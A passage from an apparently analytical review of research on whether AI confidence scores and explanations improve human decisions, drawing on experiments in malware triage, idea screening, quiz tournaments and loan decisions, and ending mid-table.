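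This remedy can put wrong probabilities in an analyst's report. If a file has an 80% chance of being malicious but the screen shows 91%, she may copy 91% into the report. Her manager may interpret 91% as 80%, but may also use it in a cost calculation, which will then be wrong. The experiments measured how closely people followed the model, and following it more closely is an improvement only when the model is reliable.

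Earlier experiments, as Nizri and colleagues summarise them, give mixed results:

| Experiment | What people saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) | Confidence scores, or explanations of single predictions | Confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's performance, but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. Explanations had no noticeable effect on that match. |
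| Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) | Confidence, stated accuracy and observed accuracy | Confidence had little effect on trust. Both kinds of accuracy had more. |
| Barbosa and colleagues (2022) | Class probabilities for ambiguous animal pictures | No significant improvement, and sometimes more scepticism |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) | Confidence higher than the model's true confidence | People made more accurate final decisions |

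Suppose a classifier is only 55% sure about a file. An analyst who sees that figure knows not to rely on the classifier, but if her own guesses on such files are right half the time, overriding it will make her decisions worse. The figure helps if she has information the classifier lacks, such as the build log. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy likewise found that the outcome depended on whether people had enough knowledge of their own to make up for the model's errors.

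The research therefore better supports using confidence figures to decide when to look for more evidence than using them as a direct aid to judgement. These experiments mostly measured immediate decisions, and an analyst with time to make a phone call might find the same figure more useful.

### When nobody can mark the answer right or wrong

All these measures of confidence depend on counting how often a system turns out to be right. For many of the recommendations that language models now draft, nobody will ever know whether they were right. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from a US national laboratory, describes work on systems for analysts, built on large general-purpose models, that would indicate how uncertain their outputs are. But if a model assigns 90% confidence to a recommendation that a company isolate a payment server, there may be no set of past cases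 to check that figure against.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose examining how widely a recommendation holds, which they call its warrant. Suppose an analyst asks a model whether to isolate a payment server after an alert or watch it first, and the model recommends isolating it. Vardi and Sedoc would estimate the warrant for that recommendation by giving the model variations of the same two-way choice.

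| Test | Invented variation | Warrant if the answer first changes here |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | The same words, ten times | None |
| Reword it without changing the choice | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | None |
| Narrow the situation | The alert arrives on payday | Conditional |
| Broaden or shift the situation | The alert concerns some other server | Basic |

A recommendation that never changes is well supported. One that changes under certain conditions is probably the most useful kind to an analyst, because it shows her what she has to find out. If the model would recommend isolating the server on most days but not on payday, she should check the date before acting.

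Vardi and Sedoc tried this on seven language models, using 100 questions without readily verifiable answers. The number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Warrant also differed from stated confidence. Two models reported 100% confidence in their answers on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, yet those answers changed when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Another model reported only 45% confidence when asked whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its answer never changed.

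To check whether the categories were meaningful, the researchers wrote or commissioned 40 further questions whose warrant experts had judged in advance. Depending on the model, the tests assigned the expected category to between 30% and 60% of these questions, compared with 25% expected by chance. On the original 100 questions, recommendations with stronger warrant tended to be about choices people agreed on. The correlations were between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the seven models, and the seventh was too weak to distinguish from chance.

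However, agreement among lay people is a doubtful standard. Participants split 14 to 8 when asked whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy. The pass-or-fail rule is also severe, because a single different answer reduces the warrant to none. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time has a 40% chance of giving a different one at least once in ten repetitions (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Testing too few variations, on the other hand, makes a recommendation look stronger than it is, because nobody has tried the one that would have changed it.

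Vardi and Sedoc did not test whether people make better decisions when they see these categories. They acknowledge that such a test needs an independent standard of a good decision, and that their method is meant for cases that lack one. They present the method as one input among several, and warn that a model that rarely changes its recommendations could be rated as having strong warrant for all of them.

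The tests also don't verify the recommendation, because every answer comes from the same model. If the model learned from a mistaken manual to isolate payment servers, its answer to each repeated or reworded question would draw on that manual again. The analyst would then be counting one source many times, as with the firewall and the intelligence service.

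## Why explanations can raise agreement without improving decisions

An explanation usually comes from the same system as the recommendation, so an analyst who treats it as independent support counts one source twice. The explanation could still help her by exposing a mistake or pointing her to something she can check. Researchers have tested many times whether explanations help, by comparing people who receive only recommendations with people who receive the same recommendations with explanations.

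### The average of 33 studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies, from 27 articles, that measured the share of decisions people got right. One analysis, with about 4,600 participants, compared people who received recommendations with explanations to people who had no help. The other, with about 7,700, compared people who received recommendations with explanations to people who received recommendations alone.

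The studies used very different tasks, so Haag put their results on a common scale:

effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation of accuracy between people

Suppose this standard deviation is 10 percentage points among a company's analysts. An effect of 0.52 would mean 5.2 more correct decisions per 100, and an effect of 0.09 would mean 0.9 more.

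| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained recommendations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained recommendations against recommendations alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

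If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who gets recommendations with explanations will be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without help about 64% of the time, and more accurate than one who gets only the recommendations about 53% of the time. Most of the benefit appears to come from the recommendations.

Even the small benefit of explanations may be overstated. Haag rated each study for flaws that could distort its result, such as failing to describe how researchers assigned participants to groups, or excluding more than a tenth of participants from the analysis. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Explanations appeared to help more in studies with a higher risk of bias. Without the four high-risk studies, the average effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so chance could account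 for it. The comparison with unaided people did not show this pattern.

Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the task and the way they present information. But the paper's figures are also consistent with a small benefit of about the same size in most experiments, plus a few exceptional tasks. Five outliers among the 68 comparisons produced most of the disagreement between studies. Removing them cut the share of variation that chance can't explain from 50% to 15%, and left the average at 0.10. The kind of explanation made no reliable difference. The averages were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could be due to chance.

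The meta-analysis has two gaps that matter for analysts. It excluded experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations, as the three fraud analysts did. It also measured only how often decisions were correct, so it would not show a rise in agreement like the one in the example of 100 malware files.

### Agreement that falls on right and wrong alike

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reports the best-known experiment to separate agreement from accuracy. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations did make participants more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Participants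 seem to have taken the explanations as a sign that the system was competent.

Some arithmetic shows why this kind of persuasion can leave accuracy where it was. Suppose an explanation makes our analyst give way to the malware classifier in 20% more of their disputes, by the same amount whether the classifier is right or wrong. A file is either malicious or clean, so in each dispute exactly one of them is right. If d is the extra share of disputes in which she gives way and r is the share in which the classifier is right, then

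change in her accuracy on disputes = d × r − d × (1 − r) = d × (2r − 1)

| Disputes in which the classifier is right | Errors corrected per 100 disputes | Errors introduced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 14 | −8 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | +16 |

When two judges are equally accurate on a two-way choice, each is right in exactly half of their disagreements. An experiment that matches the AI's accuracy to the participants' therefore falls in the second row, where indiscriminate persuasion can't change average accuracy. Matching them is sensible because it leaves room for people and the AI to correct each other. But it also means the experiment can find no effect on accuracy even when explanations have a large effect on behaviour.

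The last row describes a classifier that is far better than the analyst, so persuasion improves her decisions even though she can't tell its correct recommendations from its wrong ones. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) similarly write that where the law requires a human decision and the AI outperforms people, explanations may help the pair do as well as the AI alone, because they tend to make people trust it. An organisation could get the same result more honestly by telling the analyst how often the classifier is right when they disagree. The first row might describe the company's own installers, for which the same explanations would do harm.

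The earlier result appears to hold for language models, even though they write far more fluent reasons than the systems of 2021 could. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) reports a large experiment in which a language model supplied predictions with rationales of varying persuasiveness. The rationales increased reliance on correct and incorrect predictions alike, and none meaningfully changed accuracy compared with the prediction alone.

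### Explanations that make checking easier

Yet explanations can reduce over-reliance, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treated over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the drawbacks of accepting it unchecked. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

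The researchers varied how hard the mazes were, how hard the explanations were to follow, and how much participants could earn, and all three affected over-reliance. On a hard maze, a highlighted route saves a person a lot of work because she can trace it by eye to see whether it runs into a wall. On an easy maze, she could have checked the answer without it. If the explanation is hard to read, she may as well accept the answer or solve the maze herself. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't make checking much easier.

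Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person decide well only to the extent that it lets her verify the recommendation. Showing how the system reasoned doesn't help her decide unless it also lets her tell whether the answer is right. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

Maze tasks are unusual because a correct explanation proves the answer. An analyst can verify an explanation by confirming that a file has high entropy, but still learn little about whether the recommendation is correct.

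The theory doesn't rule out other uses of explanations. Fok and Weld consider them better suited to model development, debugging, audits and the discovery of new knowledge, where a person looks for patterns across many cases, as the model maintainers at Sandia do. Fok and Weld also allow that a person might learn from a superior model's explanations and judge later cases better on her own. Haag's meta-analysis would not capture this benefit because it excluded studies that showed explanations only after the task to help people with the next one.

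### When a check is worth the time

An explanation can therefore make checking cheaper and also make it seem unnecessary. Whether the analyst ends up checking depends on both. A check pays when

P(recommendation is wrong) × P(check catches the error) × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of alerts, a check reveals half of its mistakes, and each mistake that gets through leads to 200 minutes of later work. A check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 minutes of later work. If the check takes 12 minutes, the analyst should skip it. If an explanation takes her straight to the relevant log and cuts the check to 4 minutes, she should do it, for an average net saving of 6 minutes per alert.

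Now suppose the same explanation reads so well that she thinks the classifier is wrong only 3% of the time. She values the check at 0.03 × 0.5 × 200 = 3 minutes, so she skips even the short one, which takes 4 minutes. The classifier still makes as many mistakes as before, so she loses the 6 minutes without noticing. She would skip the 4-minute check whenever she believed the error rate was below 4%.

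The explanation in this example cut the effort of checking to a third of what it was, but it cut her estimate of the error rate to three tenths, a slightly larger reduction. The value of the check, as she sees it, fell from 83% of the effort (10/12) to 75% (3/4), so she has less reason to check than she did before the explanation. If the check catches the same share of errors as before, an explanation encourages checking only when it reduces the effort by a larger proportion than it reduces her estimate of the error rate.

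Reducing her doubt can help if explanations tend to look odd when the recommendation is wrong, because she can then save her checks for the alerts that need them. Suppose that of 100 alerts with 10 errors, 80 come with sensible-looking explanations and 20 with odd ones, and that two of the 80 and eight of the 20 are wrong. Checking an alert with a sensible-looking explanation is worth 0.025 × 0.5 × 200 = 2.5 minutes, less than the 4 minutes it takes, while checking one with an odd explanation is worth 40 minutes.

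| What the analyst has | Alerts she checks | Time spent checking | Errors caught | Net saving per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, 12-minute check | 0 | 0 min | 0 | 0 min |
| 4-minute check, belief unchanged | 100 | 400 min | 5 | 600 min |
| 4-minute check, every explanation convincing | 0 | 0 min | 0 | 0 min |
| 4-minute check, errors often look odd | 20 | 80 min | 4 | 720 min |

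The last explanation is the best of the four, even though the analyst checks far fewer alerts with it than in the second row and misses one more error. A designer who wants good decisions should therefore check whether explanations look different when the recommendation is wrong. The SHAP values for the company's installer do not look different from those for a correct recommendation.

This account assumes that people weigh costs and benefits roughly correctly, and they often don't. The loan officers in Chan's study offered less for an explanation when new information had made it more useful. An analyst also rarely knows the true error rate. If nobody tells her how closed alerts turned out, she has to guess the rate, and reading many well-written reasons will probably influence her guess.

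Better systems make the problem harder. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay required to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because they spend their effort on outputs that are nearly always correct. Suppose an organisation rewards an analyst for each error she catches, and a 4-minute check catches half of the errors. To make checking worth her while, the reward must equal 4 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 80 minutes' pay when the system is wrong 10% of the time, and 800 minutes' pay when it is wrong 1% of the time. At the 1% rate, the organisation should let her skip the check for ordinary mistakes that lose 200 minutes of work. It might still want her to check for a mistake that would take down a payment server for two days, but find that nobody is checking. The same research suggests that managers may prefer a less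 reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

There is some direct evidence that reading an explanation takes attention away from checking the advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to evaluate a prototype that advises on nurses' shift plans. When the prototype explained its advice, people looked more at the explanation and less at the plan they were deciding on. They didn't accept significantly more advice or feel surer of their decisions, although several said that explanations made them more willing to act on it. The researchers concluded that the explanations needed to be more prominent and concise. Shortening them seems sensible, but making them more prominent seems risky if people are already reading them instead of the evidence.

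### Rejecting ideas for a health prize

A larger experiment tested whether rationales would help people catch a language model's mistakes. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, receives far more applications than its judges can study, so volunteers and staff first screen out the weak ones. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, had 72 experts and 156 community screeners assess 48 real entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Each screener decided whether an entry met a minimum standard, using a fixed list of criteria, some objective and others requiring personal judgement.

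The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale. As the paper points out, GPT-4 generates the rationale by the same process that produces the recommendation, so the rationale is a plausible justification that fits the answer and doesn't reveal how GPT-4 reached it.

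Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than screeners without it. Adding a rationale did not significantly change how often screeners followed the AI on objective criteria, but it made them 12 percentage points more likely to follow it on subjective criteria.

Fok and Weld's argument would predict this difference. If the AI fails an entry because a required document is missing, the screener can look for the document, but if it fails an entry for lack of originality, she can only weigh a fluent paragraph against her own impression. Records of mouse clicks are also consistent with the argument. Screeners who engaged more with a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when they had a rationale. This doesn't prove that engagement caused the overrides, since a screener who already disagreed might have clicked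 around to find support for her view.

The team's next paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended, particularly when it recommended rejection. Persuasive rationales and rationales that were consistent across criteria influenced screeners most. That consistency would be more informative if different people had written the comments on each criterion, but one model wrote them all, so their agreement partly reflects their single author.

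The team's accounts differ on whether recommendations with rationales led to better decisions than screening without AI. The 2025 paper reports that recommendations improved decisions with or without rationales, and that adding rationales brought no further improvement. A 2026 version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. In both versions, rationales made people follow the AI more without making their decisions any better than bare recommendations did.

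The 2026 version also reports that screeners with rationales followed wrong recommendations to reject an entry disproportionately often, and so turned down more entries that an independent panel of experts thought should have advanced. The researchers argue that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI, by replacing independent checking with persuasive text. "Wrong" here means only that the panel disagreed, and nobody yet knows which of the rejected ideas would have worked. The 2025 paper cautiously calls its evidence on promising but unconventional entries "concerning".

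Still, errors of this kind should worry anyone who runs an alert queue. Another judge will review a weak entry that passes the first screen, but probably no one will look again at a good entry that fails. Similarly, if a rationale persuades an analyst to close an alert about a real attack, nothing may happen for months, and until then she will conclude from experience that the system's rationales are reliable.

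### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

In one recent study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), people used AI suggestions very well. In two tournaments, 23 experienced quiz players competed in nine teams with help from 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

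| Answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of its two agents, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams kept 98.0% of their correct first answers, and adopted a correct AI answer in 94.4% of the cases where they could have gained from one. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, participants adopted the correct AI answer in less than 40% of such cases. The players' skill, their motivation and their ability to watch how each agent performed could all help explain the gap. The task probably matters a good deal too. People who can't recall the answer to a quiz question can often recognise it and then test it against the clues, but people judging whether a hotel review is fake can't recognise the right answer in this way.

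When the team and the agents disagreed, picking the answer with the highest stated confidence did about as well as chance. One of the researchers watched recordings of the discussions and found that teams cited agreement between the agents in 54.8% of revised answers, their own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4% and stated confidence in 2.2%. The few decisions based on confidence were right 52.3% of the time.

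Explanation quality influenced how much weight players gave to an agent's stated confidence. In one match, an agent supported a team's first answer with 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer with 80%. The players read both explanations and switched to the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the actual wording of the question. Across the tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues were associated with 12% more switching away from wrong answers.

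Gor and colleagues then tested how well each of 57 features of an explanation predicted, on its own, whether the answer was correct and what people chose. Whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, predicted correctness with 76% accuracy, and coherent reasoning did so with 72%. Always guessing "correct" would have scored roughly 59%, going by the agents' overall accuracy, so the explanations contained some information about whether to believe them. But other features predicted people's choices, such as quotations (70%) and similarity of wording (66%). Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on evidence in the question, was among the best predictors of both correctness and people's choices.

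This qualifies Fok and Weld's claim a little. An explanation that proves nothing may still be a clue, as in the example of alerts whose explanations look odd when the classifier is wrong. Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky likewise found that cited sources and inconsistencies within an explanation affect people's reliance on a language model. But a fluent writer can supply quotations and familiar wording for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

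The tournament can't show how much the explanations contributed, because every AI answer came with one. The researchers also didn't vary the quality of the explanations at random, so a better agent may have both written better explanations and been right more often. The teams also made predictable mistakes, and again seemed to treat agreement as corroboration. When one agent repeated a team's wrong first answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

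### Why experts and lay people may differ

Most of the evidence against explanations comes from people with no special knowledge of the task, and professionals may do better. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a DHInsights trade report on a study in *Nature Medicine*, gives some support for this. In the study, primary care physicians and lay participants looked at images of skin with help from an AI, and the physicians resisted explanations that persuaded the lay participants.

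An explanation can raise agreement without improving decisions when the person reading it can't verify it. A physician can compare the explanation with the image and may well see that it is wrong, but a lay person who doesn't know what to look for will catch almost nothing. If her chance of catching an error is 2%, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.02 × 200 = 0.4 minutes to her, compared with 16 minutes for a physician who would catch 80% of errors. She would be right to skip the check, and the explanation can then give her only an impression of competence.

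Greater resistance doesn't by itself improve decisions, though. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) asked 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge to decide, with AI help, which internet domains to block as malicious. Those who received explanations reported lower trust afterwards than those who didn't, but they performed no better and found the task no more demanding. Participants' comments indicate that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing the AI's decision boundaries may have introduced ambiguity and made them doubt the AI.

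Lowering trust equally in good and bad recommendations is as indiscriminate as raising it equally. In the formula for disputes, d becomes negative, and an analyst who defers less often to a classifier that is usually right will make more mistakes. Roch and colleagues measured a general attitude, so people may have doubted right and wrong recommendations equally.

Experts can see that an explanation is strange, but a strange explanation is weak evidence that the recommendation is wrong, because attribution methods can credit features that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose that 10% of recommendations are wrong, and that odd features appear beside 50% of wrong recommendations and 30% of right ones. Of 100 recommendations, odd features will appear beside 5 wrong ones and 27 right ones. An expert who sees odd features should raise their estimate of the chance of an error from 10% to 5/32, or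 about 16%. Rejecting the recommendation outright would be a mistake 84% of the time, but a check that catches half of all errors is now worth about 16 minutes, so even the 12-minute check is worthwhile.

Expertise also helps less when nobody can check the claim. In the idea-screening experiment, rationales affected experts and community screeners similarly. Lane and colleagues defined an expert as someone affiliated with MIT Solve, including employees and financial sponsors, so the experts may not have known much about global health. But even a real authority can't look up whether an idea is original enough. A trained intelligence analyst judging a foreign government's intentions has a similar problem.

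Being good at a task doesn't make someone good at using AI for it. Among the quiz teams, those of middling skill best balanced accepting and rejecting the agents' answers. Some of the strongest teams rejected help they needed, while some of the weakest relied on the agents too much.

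## How explanation formats compare

When Haag pooled experiments from many tasks, the kind of explanation made no reliable difference to accuracy. That average could hide differences between tasks, because each format reveals some mistakes and conceals others, and might work well on one task and badly on another. "Format" also covers both what information an explanation gives, such as feature contributions or similar past cases, and whether it is displayed as numbers, colours, bars or sentences. An experiment that changes both at once can't show which one mattered.

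### One false alarm in seven formats

The company's own installer is a useful test case because it is harmless but the classifier scored it at 0.91. A good explanation would help the analyst discover the mistake.

Presented as numbers, the feature attribution is +0.50 for high entropy, +0.27 for memory-writing functions and +0.12 for the missing signature. Such numbers can reveal that a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. If the file's creation date had contributed +0.50, the analyst would have good reason to doubt the score. But all three features here are reasonable signs of malware, and the numbers don't show the harmless reasons a file might have them.

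A bar chart shows the same numbers as lengths, so the analyst can see at a glance that entropy accounts for more than half of the score. This would help her notice a classifier that relies heavily on one feature. But a chart has room for only a few bars, so she can't tell whether the omitted features push the score in the opposite direction.

Highlighting colours the parts of a file that moved the score. It is probably the quickest way to spot an irrelevant word, such as the "Posting" that the newsgroup classifier relied on. But it can show only features that have a specific place in the file. In the installer, it could mark the calls to memory-writing functions, which account for 0.27 of the score, but not the missing signature (0.12) or the entropy of the whole file (0.50). Colouring single words also misses combinations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*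 gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with evidence, both of which contain the name "Rodney". The match supports the verdict, but colouring each word separately doesn't show it.

For an experiment on loan decisions, Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, used standard methods to generate explanations in the form of similar examples, rules and counterfactuals. These methods would also work on files. To find similar examples, they divided each feature by its standard deviation, so that no feature dominated because of its units, and showed the three nearest training cases. If the installer's nearest neighbours were all packed malware, the analyst might realise that the classifier had never learned from software like her company's.

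However, the nearest file may not be the most similar in the features the classifier uses. Suppose the display scales each difference by the feature's standard deviation, which is 1 for entropy and 20 MB for file size. A file that differs from the installer by 0.2 in entropy and 40 MB in size is √(0.2² + 2²) = 2.0 away, while a file that differs by 1.5 in entropy and 2 MB in size is √(1.5² + 0.1²) = 1.5 away. The display would pick the second file. If the classifier ignores size, the first file is a far better guide to how it treats the installer.

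A rule might be "if a file has high entropy, memory-writing functions and no signature, it is malicious". Of the seven formats, rules best help an analyst predict the classifier's next mistake, because the analyst can see that every compressed, unsigned installer will trigger the same alarm. Cau and Spano's rules came with percentages for coverage, the share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions, and precision, which measures how well the rule predicts the classifier's output. A careless reader could mistake 97% precision for a 97% chance of malware. If the classifier wrongly labels all of the company's installers malicious, a rule that does the same still matches it perfectly.

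The counterfactual explanation shows that adding a valid signature and removing the memory-writing functions would have lowered the score to 0.38. Counterfactuals can reveal that a verdict depends on something trivial. If renaming the file had been enough to lower the score this much, nobody should rely on the 0.91. But the installer can't work without the memory-writing functions, and many other changes would also lower the score. Someone has to choose which changes to show, and the analyst never sees the rest. Cau and Spano used software that picks three changes that differ from one another.

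An analyst can check a rationale such as "The file appears to be packed and to inject code into another process" against the file and catch a factual error, for example that the file injects nothing. The rationale doesn't show how much each reason affected the model's output, or whether the model used those reasons at all.

### The same attribution as colours, bars and sentences

Spillner and colleagues asked 283 participants to predict which students would drop out of university, and tried to vary only how the explanations were displayed. One group saw feature attributions as colours in the table of student data, another saw them as a bar chart, and a third saw them as a paragraph of text. A control group saw no explanation.

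When the system disagreed with a participant's first answer, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching to the system's answer by 6.5, compared with no explanation. The bar chart multiplied them by 4.9, and colours made no significant difference. The paper describes these results as "times as likely", but they are odds ratios, which exaggerate the effect if read as ratios of probabilities. If 40% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise that to 81%, or about twice as many. Text had a smaller effect on people with experience of AI, multiplying their odds of switching by only about 1.8 (6.5 × 0.28).

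This persuasion is a problem because people also switched when the system was wrong. Among people without AI experience, those who read text switched in 76.7% of cases where the system was right and 73.3% of cases where it was wrong. Among people with AI experience, the figures for text were 51.1% and 36.9%. That 14-point gap is about the same as the gap across all participants and displays (48% and 34%). Experienced people who saw the bar chart switched more often when the system was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%).

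These figures are rough because each participant saw only four wrong recommendations and the researchers did not test the breakdown by experience statistically. They also ran the groups in two rounds and used different systems. For the groups with colours or no explanation, they fixed the recommendations in advance and then worked out how well each feature fitted them. For the groups with text or bar charts, they used a trained model and SHAP. Some of the advantage of text over colours may come from this change of system, so the comparison between text and bar charts is more reliable.

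### Loans with examples, rules and counterfactuals

Cau and Spano varied the information participants saw as well as how it was displayed. They asked 288 online participants, most of whom knew little about lending, to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy on test data, which was 83%. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation each: a feature attribution, similar examples, a rule or counterfactuals. The AI was right on five of the eight applications.

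The researchers expected feature attributions to produce the best accuracy, but they didn't, and pairwise comparisons showed no reliable difference between any two groups. In the abstract, the researchers attribute better overall accuracy to counterfactuals, but that result (p = 0.015) missed the 0.01 threshold they had planned to use because they were testing several hypotheses.

An additional analysis is more favourable to counterfactuals. If its coefficients are read in the usual way, with wrong recommendations as the baseline, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong (e^0.87) and barely changed them when it was right (e^(0.87 − 0.84), or 1.03). If this result held up, counterfactuals would be doing what explanations are supposed to do. But the researchers ran this analysis after their planned tests, and it rests on three wrong recommendations.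 They also interpret it less favourably, as a sign that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but may confuse people when the AI is right.

Participants found counterfactuals, the most promising format, harder to understand than feature attributions. A designer who asked people which format was clearest might well have rejected counterfactuals. The plain confidence figure had a more certain effect than any of the four formats. The odds of participants following the AI were 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low.

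Older experiments disagree about whether similar examples work better than feature attributions. Cau and Spano describe a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues on predicting people's incomes, in which examples improved accuracy when the AI was right, while feature attributions seemed to increase over-reliance when it was wrong. In another 2023 study, on stock trading, people over-relied on a confident but mistaken AI more with examples than with feature attributions or rules.

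### A comparison using security alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared formats on a task much closer to the analyst's. Rajhans is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software and so has an interest in such tools. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four in each format, into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Rajhans built the alerts from internal threat-intelligence patterns and synthetic harmless events, and two senior analysts checked the answer key beforehand.

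| Format | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| Rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence display with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

Each row covers 96 decisions (24 × 4), so the difference between 82% and 78% is about four decisions. That difference was not statistically significant, but the 17-point gap between the best and worst formats is less likely to be due to chance.

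The paper doesn't report how often the recommendations were correct, or how accurate participants were on correct and incorrect recommendations separately. If most were correct, a format could raise accuracy just by making people agree more often. The study also had no group without an explanation. The combined format also scored highest on a questionnaire that the paper presents as a measure of "trust calibration", but the questionnaire measures how much people trust the system, not whether their trust matched its accuracy.

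The counterfactuals in this experiment may have worked well because they gave analysts a fact to look up. One stated that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. A counterfactual about a borrower's income does not give an analyst anything similar to check. But participants spent about 20 seconds on an alert, while analysts at the university security centre described earlier spent many minutes on a ticket and had time to look things up whatever the format. Rajhans calls the resulting design guidelines preliminary.

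### Longer rationales from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked, so their designers face different choices: how long the reasons should be, whether to add sources, and whether to express uncertainty.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) provides earlier evidence on explanation length, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answer to an exam or trivia question and estimated the chance that it was right. The researchers could measure the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, but participants saw only its written answer.

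The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary rationales scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers to doubt, but the rationales conveyed very little of it to readers.

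In a further experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long rationales had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest version had about nine words and gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident that the answer was right when the text was longer. But the AUC, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long rationales and 0.57 for the version with no reasons, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that the two did not differ.

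The researchers also varied whether the text claimed to be sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the model's internal confidence. Readers gave higher estimates when the text claimed more certainty. To simulate a model that expresses doubt when its internal confidence is low, the researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched that confidence. In this subset, people's estimates followed the models' accuracy more closely.

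Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because few knew the subjects. Across these experiments, when people gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Honest expressions of uncertainty are more useful to people who can look up the answer.

### Sources and contradictions

Giving people sources is one way to let them check whether an answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictitious assistant answered each question with or without a rationale, and with or without links to three sources. Half of its answers were wrong.

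| Answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
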